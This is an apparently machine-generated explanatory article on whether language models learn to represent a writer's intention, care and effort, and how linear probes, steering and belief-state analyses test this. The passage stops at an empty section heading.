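# Whether Language Models Learn Concepts Such as Effort and Intention from Text, and How to Probe for Them

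## What it means for a language model to represent effort or intention

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is after a given stretch of text. Developers set the numbers stored in the model by having it predict vast amounts of text. People wrote most of that text for some purpose, such as complaining, passing an exam or selling a car, and only some of them took trouble over it. Interpretability research studies the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. One question in that field is whether these computed numbers come to track the writer's intention and effort, which are latent variables, meaning that they shape the text without being written in it.

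Take a short letter of complaint:

> I am writing about the washing machine I bought from you on 3 March (order 4471). The door seal leaks. Your engineer came on 11 March and again on 19 March, and I enclose both of his reports. Your guarantee entitles me to a replacement, and I would like one by 30 April.

Any reader of the letter can see that the customer wants a new machine. A reader may also guess that she looked up the dates, read the guarantee and went over the letter before posting it, though she mentions none of this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives some idea of what a model might register about such a writer. It lists the reasons models gave when researchers asked them who or what had written a text, including tone and stance, typos, unpolished sentences, and turns of phrase that suggest the writer's first language. However, a model's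 stated reasons are weak evidence about the calculation behind its answer, and a model could pick up every date in the letter without computing anything that corresponds to care.

### Intention, deliberation, care and effort

The intention behind a piece of writing is the goal the writer pursues by writing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word: intention for the future (the customer intends to go to court in May if nothing happens), the intention with which someone acts (she writes in order to get a new machine), and intentional action (she is typing on purpose). The working definition here is the second use, applied to writing. It excludes foreseen side effects, since the customer may know that her letter will embarrass the engineer without writing it for that purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a mental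 state, and some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe treat intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it, but a researcher can sort letters by what their writers want without settling that dispute.

Deliberation is weighing alternatives before choosing one, as when the customer considers asking for a refund and decides against it. Care is attention to whether the text is right and serves its purpose. Effort is the time and attention the writer puts into reaching the goal.

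Defining effort as the use of resources, such as time, is one of several options. Bermúdez and Massin's *Efforts and their Feelings* describes resource theories alongside theories that equate effort with exerting a force against resistance, and others that equate it with whatever brings an agent's actual performance closer to the best it could do. All of them treat effort as action toward a goal. The resource definition suits writing because an observer can time it, but the same hour may be easy for a solicitor and gruelling for someone writing in a second language.

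Effort also differs from care. *Two Concepts of Effort* (2022) distinguishes the effort someone puts in from "teleological effort", an active focus on reaching the goal, which may call for putting in less. Bermúdez and Massin point out that how much effort someone makes is often uncorrelated with success. For example, a tired person may spend all evening on a complaint letter and still get the order number wrong, while someone with practice can write a careful one in five minutes.

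Of the four, effort is the hardest to find in a text. A writer's intention usually shapes what they ask for, and a careless writer tends to leave errors. The writer's effort comes before anyone reads the text, so readers see only the traces it leaves.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Click data showed how long each worker took between opening a job post and submitting a proposal, which employers could not see. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one fitted its job post. Across some 572,000 applications made before the release of ChatGPT, time alone (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in the scores. The same worker also wrote better-fitted proposals when she took longer. The proposals therefore carried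 a faint trace of the time spent on them. Some of the faintness must come from the measures, since the recorded time includes breaks and a score for tailoring misses other signs of effort.

Then the platform added a tool that drafts proposals at the click of a button. Among proposals produced with the tool, more time spent was now associated with less tailored text. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports a similar change on Freelancer, where AI assistance let workers produce more polished cover letters with less effort and employers began to give the letters less weight. An association between polish and effort that a model could have learned from text written in 2021 may not hold for text written in 2024.

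Better measurement would not remove the whole difficulty. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) examines a score that uses how well a person's prompt predicts an AI-assisted text to estimate the share of the text that the person contributed. For one model, the same articles averaged 85 percent human or 15 percent human, depending on how much of the prompt the evaluator saw. The paper also derives a limit: if a machine could have written the recorded prompt, any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half the contribution at stake. Contribution differs from effort, but a similar problem applies. An evening of rewriting and a ten-second request to an assistant can produce the same complaint letter, word for word. Neither a reader of that letter nor a readout of a model's response to it could establish which history produced it, though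 a readout might indicate which is likelier.

Raters who label texts for effort may partly be labelling how good the texts are, if they associate effort with quality. Psychologists proposed in 2004 that people take a maker's effort as a sign of quality. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records mixed results for a later attempt to repeat two of the original experiments. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) found that the inference depended on whether they had first put in participants' minds the folk theory that good art takes effort or the one that it takes talent.

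### Whose effort, whose intention

A mental state belongs to someone, and a model's activity can involve at least three candidates.

One possibility is that a model represents the effort or intention of the writer. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) used language models' hidden states to predict how distressed or empathic writers were. The distress was the writer's own, whether or not the text was about distress.

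The effort or intention may also belong to a person in the text, or to a user whom the text portrays. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a detector for ambition from sentences such as one in which Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. The ambition belongs to Jake. The sentence itself, which GPT-4o wrote, is no more ambitious than the matching one about Sarah, who only wants her followers to see something. Similar caution applies to *They Infer What You Meant*, in which Kwon (2026) studied what people want when they show a model something they have made. In one pair of messages, the sender presents a birdhouse in identical words, after an opening that expresses pride in one message and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon calls the target the sender's intent and separates it from a user's attributes and from a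 story character's beliefs. But the messages came from templates and nobody had built the birdhouse, so the intent a model can pick up there is that of the sender depicted in the message.

The third possibility is that the model represents its own effort, regardless of who wrote the problem or how long they took. The model may write pages of working for one problem and a single line for another. A researcher can test whether its activations before it writes the first word can be used to predict how much working will follow.

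A detector that responds to "Anna rewrote the letter four times" has found effort that the text attributes to Anna. This is easy to confuse with the effort of writing the sentence itself, which takes a few seconds.

### Layers, probes and steering

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first splits text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream,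 and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

After its last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the network to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in its training text, which produces a base model. Post-training adjusts the base model further. Developers may train it on examples of instructions and good responses, or on human ratings of its answers. They may also train it to write out a long chain of thought before answering, which makes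 it a reasoning model.

A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations. It computes a score

w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With only three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5 give 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. To turn the score z into a probability, the probe applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which here gives 0.73. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe of this form on the last token's activation, with labels for whether each sentence is grammatical. Training chooses w and b to make the correct labels probable, with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself stays fixed. The weights w then mark a direction among the activations,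 along which the concept is said to vary.

Steering intervenes on the same numbers. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how far to push. If v = (0, 0, 1) and α = 2, the example activation becomes (0.5, −1.2, 4.0), and the probe's score rises from 1.0 to 2.6. That rise is mere arithmetic, since the score always changes by α times w·v. What matters is whether the model's output changes.

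### Four claims of rising strength

At minimum, saying that a model represents the care behind the complaint letter could mean that it uses the word "careful" correctly, calling this letter careful and a garbled version careless, and giving sensible reasons. Such behaviour can be brittle. Keller and Eisenmann review the dispute over false-belief tests, in which the model must predict what a person will wrongly believe, for example about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed the standard version but failed in many cases after a small change, such as making the bag transparent. Other researchers traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, since models often succeeded when told explicitly that the person could see inside. One wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept, and the model may get the right answer because it has memorised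 the puzzle.

A more demanding claim is that a readout recovers the concept from the activations. A philosophical tradition supports treating this as evidence of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with Fred Dretske's view that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. But that condition is easy to meet. If all the careful letters in a training set are long, a probe can learn length instead of care. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that what follows from a probe's success is "less obvious" than it may seem.

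To say that a model represents an intention is also to claim that the readout holds when the wording changes. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings for the two intents and tested it on an eighth pair. At its best layer the probe made no errors, while a classifier given only which words occurred did no better than chance. Even a probe that passes this test may be detecting something broader than the concept the researcher named. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a readout of incoherent statements that still worked on new families of examples, but the model's errors suggested something broader than impossibility, a sense that the statement is hard to interpret in the ordinary way. Similarly, a probe for "care" might have found formality instead.

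The hardest claim to establish is the causal one, that changing the representation changes behaviour. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon's probe detected that a sender wanted appreciation, but the model still offered unrequested feedback about a third of the time. Steering raised the share of replies without such feedback from 65 to 98 percent. The direction that worked came from a later layer, which Kwon found by search. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for the two intents, failed at the layer where the probe was most accurate. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee a way to change behaviour. Successful steering also shows only how the model behaves when steered, which leaves some doubt about what it does without steering.

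Philosophers have built the causal requirement into their definitions. Harding's 2023 criteria require that activations carry information about a feature, that the system use it to perform its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes each finding less general, which is a problem for anyone who wants to speak of "the" effort representation in a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps the requirements of accuracy and use, and adds coherence and uniformity for beliefs. Neither paper keeps misrepresentation as a separate test.

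None of the four claims implies that a model has experiences. Andreas argues that models sometimes infer a writer's beliefs and goals and that these inferences drive their output, but adds that this does not make them human-like in any general sense. Bermúdez and Massin distinguish effort from the feeling of effort even in people, who have both. If a model's activations tracked the customer's effort, the effort would still be hers. If they tracked the length of the model's own working, they would track an amount of computation, and whether any feeling accompanies it would be a separate question.

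## Why predicting text could teach a model about its writers

A language model is pretrained only on text. No label in its training data records what the customer with the leaking washing machine wanted or how long she spent on her letter. Researchers disagree about how much the model could learn about her from text alone.

### The objection that text is only form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what people mean by it. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. They argue that no amount of text can teach a model this pairing, because text contains only the expressions (the marks on a page, which they call form).

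In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually impersonates one of the two. It can make small talk, but it fails when the other castaway, chased by a bear and holding a couple of sticks, asks how to make a weapon, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any stick. In a second illustration, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that such tests are unfair, and say that the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

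They also concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial access to what the code does. Ordinary prose contains something similar. When people write "sorry for the typos, I'm on the bus" above a message full of typos, they put a description of haste next to an example of it.

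The argument is strongest for reference, meaning which things in the world a word picks out, and weaker for differences between writers. An octopus that has never seen a coconut could still notice that one castaway's messages get shorter and have more spelling mistakes in the evenings, and tracking this would improve its predictions. It would not know that tiredness was the cause, only that something makes several features of the messages change together.

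### From beliefs and desires to sentences

Andreas builds his case on this kind of hidden cause. In his account a person has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the person forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention gives rise to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(agent),  I ~ p(intention | B, D),  U ~ p(utterance | I)

where "~" means "is drawn from". The training data contain only the utterances. But the opening of a document is evidence about B, D and I, and these constrain how the document goes on. Andreas imagines a text that starts to offer evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else a person with that belief would say, even though the belief is false and rare.

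Andreas claims that models sometimes infer mental states and that these inferences drive their output. Both claims cover other people mentioned in a text as well as its writer. He describes the inferred representations as partial and approximate. He also acknowledges that his scheme is simplified, since some text comes from automatic processes and some is written without any particular communicative intention. The scheme also leaves out effort, though one could add it at the last step, since the same intention produces different letters depending on how long the writer works on them.

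In one experiment he cites, a model answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully, the share of true answers rose from roughly 38 to 58 percent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20 percent. The model thus answered differently for different supposed authors. However, the prompt stated that the professor had been careful, whereas a model would have to infer the customer's care from her letter.

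### A careful writer or a hasty one

A small calculation with invented figures shows how inferring a writer's care could help a model predict text. Suppose complaint letters come in equal numbers from careful and hasty writers, and one letter contains three cues. A cue's likelihood ratio is its probability in a careful writer's letter divided by its probability in a hasty writer's letter.

| Cue | Likelihood ratio | Odds, careful to hasty |
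|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 |
| Gives the order number | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Gives the date of each visit | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| Misspells the company's name | 1/4 | 2 to 1 |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues occur independently among writers of the same kind. If careful people who give the order number nearly always give the dates too, the dates add little evidence, and multiplying by their ratio of 2 would count the same evidence twice.

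Odds of 2 to 1 that the writer is careful mean a probability of 2/3. If careful writers add a citation, such as one to a clause of the guarantee, with probability 0.30 and hasty writers do so with probability 0.06, the best forecast without the cues is their average, 0.18. With the cues, it is 2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.06 = 0.22.

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next, measured in nats. If a citation follows, a forecast of 22 percent rather than 18 percent lowers the penalty by ln(0.22/0.18), or about 0.20 nats. If none follows, it raises the penalty by about 0.05 nats. Citations follow in only 22 percent of such letters, so the better forecast lowers the average penalty by about 0.005 nats.

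That helps very little with one prediction, but the model can use the same estimate again when it predicts the spelling of the next long word or whether the letter will end with a deadline. The estimate also improves as the letter goes on. A careful writer is five times as likely to include a citation, so once one appears, the odds that the writer is careful rise to 10 to 1.

A model could make all these forecasts without computing anything that corresponds to care, by associating order numbers directly with citations, for example. For a few cues, that works just as well. But with a hundred cues and a hundred things to forecast, it would need 10,000 separate associations, whereas a single running estimate of care needs 100 links in and 100 links out. Using the estimate can therefore help a network with limited capacity, although training may not find it.

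### Small models that infer an author

Andreas tested the idea in an invented world described by simple propositions. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten propositions each. Each article had a single author, whose type was not stated in the text. He then trained a recurrent network on the articles. This is an older kind of language model that processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it.

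A linear readout of the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98 percent accuracy on new articles. Andreas then set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. Without this intervention, it wrote articles consistent with each type in roughly equal shares. Its articles taken together therefore expressed no consistent view, though a single article could keep to one author's view.

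This is good evidence for both claims, but the artificial setup favored them. The author's type was the only hidden variable, it never changed within an article, and it determined which propositions could appear. The result also makes the dispute with Bender and Koller narrower than it looks. The network separated A-type from B-type authors with no access to actual cats or elephants. Andreas, who had the labels, supplied the names "A" and "B", just as a researcher who finds a "care" direction supplies its name.

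In an earlier study of real text, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which it processed one byte (roughly one character) at a time. When they fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's 4,096 units, they found that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, against 92.88 percent for all the units together. When they fixed the unit's value while the network generated text, the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, depending on the value. Training had used no sentiment labels, though the researchers needed some to find the unit.

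Andreas treats this as a representation of a communicative intention, namely to express an attitude to the product. That is reasonable, but the review's words already express the attitude. A paid reviewer who never opened the box could write the same praise, and the experiment would not distinguish that reviewer from a delighted customer.

In chess, a player's strength is a hidden property closer to the quality of someone's work. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies a language model trained on records of chess moves. A probe on the model's activations between turns 25 and 35 estimated White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, with an average error of 150 points. A probe on an untrained network with random weights had an error of 215, which was that low only because most of the players had similar ratings. The trained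 model also did clearly better than the random one at the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. Playing strength helps to predict moves, and this model came to carry information about it, but a rating describes a player over many games and doesn't measure how hard the player tried in a particular one.

A model that has estimated a writer's skill or care may still encode knowledge that doesn't show in its predictions. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess transformer that receives a player's rating as an input and predicts the move that a player of that strength would make. The researchers chose positions in which a low rating led it to predict a blunder and a high rating led it to predict the best move. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96 percent accuracy, which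 hardly varied with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. So Maia-2 still encodes what it needs for strong play while it predicts weak play, at least in positions picked for this contrast. By analogy, a model continuing a careless letter could encode the right spelling of the company's name and still predict the wrong one. A probe that found the right spelling would be measuring the model's knowledge rather than the writer's care, which the model might encode elsewhere or not at all.

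### Keeping track of a hidden state

The writers so far stay the same throughout a text. A real writer may start carefully and grow tired. A hidden Markov model can describe this: it is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the process, but sees only the tokens, can assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities, written as a list η, are the observer's belief state. When token x arrives, the new belief is

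η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up the entries of the numerator. In the letter example, η = (2/3, 1/3). If writers never change, the matrix for a citation has 0.30 and 0.06 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The numerator is then (0.20, 0.02), which adds up to 0.22, the same forecast as before. Dividing by 0.22 gives (0.91, 0.09), which matches the earlier odds of 10 to 1. For a writer who tires, the entries off the diagonal would hold the chances of switching.

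Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from such processes. Since they had built the processes, they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. One process had three hidden states and three tokens. Beliefs about three states can be drawn as points in a triangle, and here the correct beliefs formed a fractal. A linear regression from the last layer's 64 numbers to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal. It also did so when fitted to a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

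In that process, a regression cannot separate the belief from the forecast of the next token. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between their transformer's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). No single layer, including the last, represented the full pattern well, and it appeared only when they combined all the layers. A fact about the writer that helps predict only a later paragraph could be stored in the same way, and a probe of one layer might miss it.

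The sources these transformers learned had at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version. They also had not tested whether their networks used the beliefs.

There is now some evidence on that from large models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. The language models came to predict the letters well without further training. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about the hidden state from the models' activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing the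 part of the activations that held this belief with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while replacing it with one that held the correct belief left them about as good as before. They also found that the activations often held useful information that the output did not reflect.

The models needed 5,000 to 10,000 symbols before their predictions settled, while a complaint letter has perhaps a hundred tokens, but the models had to learn an unfamiliar process from the prompt. A model trained on millions of letters has already learned how letters are usually written, so it only has to infer what sort of person is writing this one. Shai and colleagues, who treat users as separate components of the training data, similarly suggest that the model must infer which user it is dealing with and what state that user is currently in.

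### Why a concept might lie along a direction

Even if a model tracks the writer's care, a linear probe finds it only if it lies along a direction. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give conditions under which something close to this follows from next-token prediction. Let c be a combination of hidden concepts, such as careful, complaining and formal, let x be the text so far and y the next token. They assume that the concepts generate both x and y, and that x offers no further help with y once the concepts are known. Then

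p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), summed over all combinations c,

which is the calculation that gave 0.22. A language model reaches p(y | x) by another route. It multiplies its last-layer representation f(x) by a fixed vector g(y) for each token, and converts the scores f(x)·g(y) into probabilities.

If training has succeeded perfectly, the two routes agree. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule gives

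log p(y | x) = b(y) + Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) − h(x, y)

where b(y) does not depend on the text, and h(x, y) is a remainder, the average of log p(c | x, y) over the concepts that y suggests. On the model's side, log p(y | x) is f(x)·g(y) minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes that term and leaves a linear equation in f(x). With one such equation for each dimension of f(x), it is possible to solve for f(x). If the remainders are small enough, the result is

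f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

Here the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts given the text. A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. Logarithms suit a network whose layers add their results. In the example, the log odds of care are ln 4 + ln 2 − ln 4 = ln 2, so each cue adds or subtracts its own amount.

The approximation depends on three conditions and on ε, the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong after both x and y are known.

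The diversity condition requires enough tokens whose vectors point in independent directions once g(y₀) is subtracted from each. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs y₀ and 4,096 other tokens. The condition rules out vocabularies for which part of the representation has no influence on the output. Liu and colleagues consider it mild, and it probably is for vocabularies of many thousands of tokens.

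The total-variation condition limits how much the evidence about the writer, from each token on its own, can differ among the chosen tokens. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. The total variation between p(c | y), for any chosen token y, and p(c | y₀) must shrink faster than 1/|log ε| as ε approaches zero. "Herewith" and "lol" could not both be chosen, for example, because they suggest such different writers. The drawback is that the differences between tokens also determine how much weight the concepts get when the equations for f(x) are set up, and tokens that satisfy the condition well reveal little about the writer.

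The coverage condition is similar but takes the text into account. Swapping one chosen token for another after the same x may change the log probability of any combination by at most δ, and the approximation requires δ to approach zero. A citation would violate this condition in the example, because the probability that the writer is hasty is 0.09 if a citation follows and 0.40 if none does, a difference of about 1.5 in log probability.

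The approximation also requires ε itself to approach zero, so the text must almost completely determine the concepts. In the example, ε is 0.09 with a citation and 0.40 without one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent or tone may shape a sentence without being observable in it. Their theorem allows for such concepts, but its approximation is least reliable for them, and a writer's effort is probably among the worst cases.

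Two other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real text. The next word depends on the last one even when the writer's aims are fixed, so c would have to include the grammar of the unfinished sentence and much else. Twenty yes-or-no concepts already give more than a million combinations, and c would need far more. A representation of 4,096 numbers cannot preserve that many log probabilities separately, so a linear map from the probabilities to the activations does not guarantee that every concept can be recovered from the activations.

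In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that linear classifiers recovered the hidden concepts more accurately when the observed data contained more information about them. They also tested models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families on 27 concepts that distinguish pairs of words, such as gender for "man" and "woman". The direction for each concept lined up much more with the classifier for that concept than with the classifiers for the others. This agrees with the theorem, but contrasts between single words are much simpler than care or intention.

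The theorem also differs from the findings on belief states. It concerns the logarithms of probabilities, and only in the last layer, whereas Shai and colleagues fitted the probabilities themselves. A readout cannot be exactly linear in both. A model can also predict well without a linear layout, as Shai and colleagues note in mentioning a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without one. Whether a concept is represented along a line therefore depends partly on how training proceeds.

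Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked this out exactly for a simple network with two yes-or-no concepts. Their examples are shape and colour, but the mathematics would be the same for care and genre. Take the direction from the average hasty complaint to the average careful one, and the corresponding direction for job applications. The cosine similarity α between the two is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. At the end of training,

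α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is the part of care's effect on the input that reverses between genres, divided by the part that stays the same. The same ratio for the targets, which are what the network learns to produce, is ν_y. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6.

Under their assumptions, this also predicts how well a probe trained on complaints works on job applications. A probe with a 2.3 percent error rate when the directions are parallel would have an error rate of about 11.5 percent at α = 0.6. Perfect alignment requires νₓ or ν_y to be zero. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction makes a clean target unlikely, because each target is a single draw from many possible words. Alignment can also rise and then fall during training.

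Yang and colleagues checked one consequence of the theory in Gemma 4, a current open model. The theory predicts that a network's nonlinear steps, which do more than scale and add its values, weaken alignment. When they removed the nonlinear step just before the activations they measured, alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. Probes that had to generalise gained about one percentage point on average. The exact solutions assume a much simpler network and convenient symmetries in the data, and Yang and colleagues say that extending them to deep nonlinear networks is difficult. Their work still gives a reason to expect that a "care" direction learned from one genre will fit another only roughly.

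### What prediction does not reward

A model gains little from tracking a hidden cause that barely changes the text. Sentiment affects a large share of the words in a product review, and Radford and colleagues' network learned to track it after training only on product reviews. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, extra labelled examples scarcely improved the results. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network was insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews. Tracking a writer's care might reduce the prediction loss by 0.005 nats here and there, and it competes for the model's capacity with topic, grammar and everything else that helps prediction. Probing is therefore needed to test whether base models trained on ordinary text represent a writer's intent or care.

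A model can also learn the wrong hidden cause during training. Andreas compares this to decades of attempts to learn grammar from unlabelled sentences. The models in that work often learned incorrect structures, but a few dozen annotated examples helped greatly. He suggests that a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way.

Annotation would help a model learn about effort more than extra text would, because different amounts of effort can produce the same text. Suppose an experienced solicitor who spends ten minutes on a complaint and a beginner who spends an hour are equally likely to write any given complaint. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every complaint, so training on more of them would not change the odds between the two writers. Length and genre are also hard to separate from effort. Formal complaints tend to be long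 and full of dates whoever writes them, and a single variable for polish could predict the next word about as well as separate variables for effort, skill, length and genre.

The theory of belief states makes this point precise. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. According to Shai and colleagues, an optimal predictor needs to distinguish two pasts only when they lead to different probabilities for the future text. It therefore doesn't need to distinguish two writers who would continue in the same way, even if they have different thoughts or spend different amounts of time writing.

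Some text contains evidence of a writer's effort beyond the finished piece. Forum users post many times, and a few mention how long a post took. If a model's training documents keep one person's posts together, it can learn how well that person usually writes and detect when a post is worse than usual. It could then begin to separate skill from effort, though it might still confuse a post that someone tried hard on but wrote badly with one they put little effort into.

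## Probes that read what a writer wants and how well they write

Asking a language model what a writer wants may not show whether the model has picked it up. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models which German texts were written by people and which by AI systems. The models' answers separated the two groups poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round, while linear probes on the same models' activations separated them well. But classifiers that used only short runs of words also did well, so the probes' accuracy alone doesn't show that the models had computed anything beyond the wording. What a probe can show depends on how researchers build it and what they compare it with.

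### How to build and check a probe

A probe needs a concept defined clearly enough that people agree on the labels, or it has nothing definite to find. Abdelwahab and colleagues drafted a definition of ambition, labelled examples by hand, and added any feature they had relied on that the draft left out. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, a higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. Four people then labelled 397 examples independently, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A definition of care in complaint letters would have to specify, for instance, whether a flawless but routine letter from a practised writer shows care.

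The researcher then needs pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Differences in length are easy to miss. In one of Laubrock's collections, the AI and human chat messages differed considerably in length, so he discarded messages shorter than 25 words and cut the rest to their first 25.

Researchers must next choose which token and layer to probe. They usually take the last token, because attention draws only on earlier tokens and the last one can therefore carry information from the whole text. They can also average the activations of all the tokens. Many try every layer and report the best result, which overstates the accuracy if they use the same test data to pick the layer and to score it.

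There are two common ways to fit the direction. One is to train a linear probe with a sigmoid, known as a logistic probe, and take its weights. The other is simply to subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference of means and the best linear classifier can give quite different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and letters from writers who want a replacement average 2 higher on the first number and 1 higher on the second than letters from writers who want a refund. The difference of means is then d = (2, 1). Suppose also that, among letters of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the numbers vary independently and both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, so w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). Because d points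 mostly along the first number and w mostly along the second, their cosine similarity is only about 0.55.

The researcher must also decide which texts to hold out for testing. A random split can put the same phrase in both the training and the test data, and the probe can then succeed by recognising it. Holding out whole phrasings prevents this. Topics should be held out too. Laubrock kept each human text and all the AI texts derived from it on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not score well by recognising the subject.

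Two comparisons help interpret a probe's accuracy. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows how accurate it can be by chance when it has many weights and few examples. A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only which words occur, shows how well the words alone predict the labels. Shuffling cannot show this because it breaks the labels' link to the words as well as to the concept.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines a baseline of this kind with an upper limit. The floor is the score that simple inputs, chosen in advance, can already achieve. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

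U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores 0.6 recovers a quarter of the range between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, but five-sixths of the range between a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7. Garg computed floors from the input text for four influential probing studies, which claimed, among other things, that models represent whether statements are true and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

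### Whether a sender wants praise or criticism

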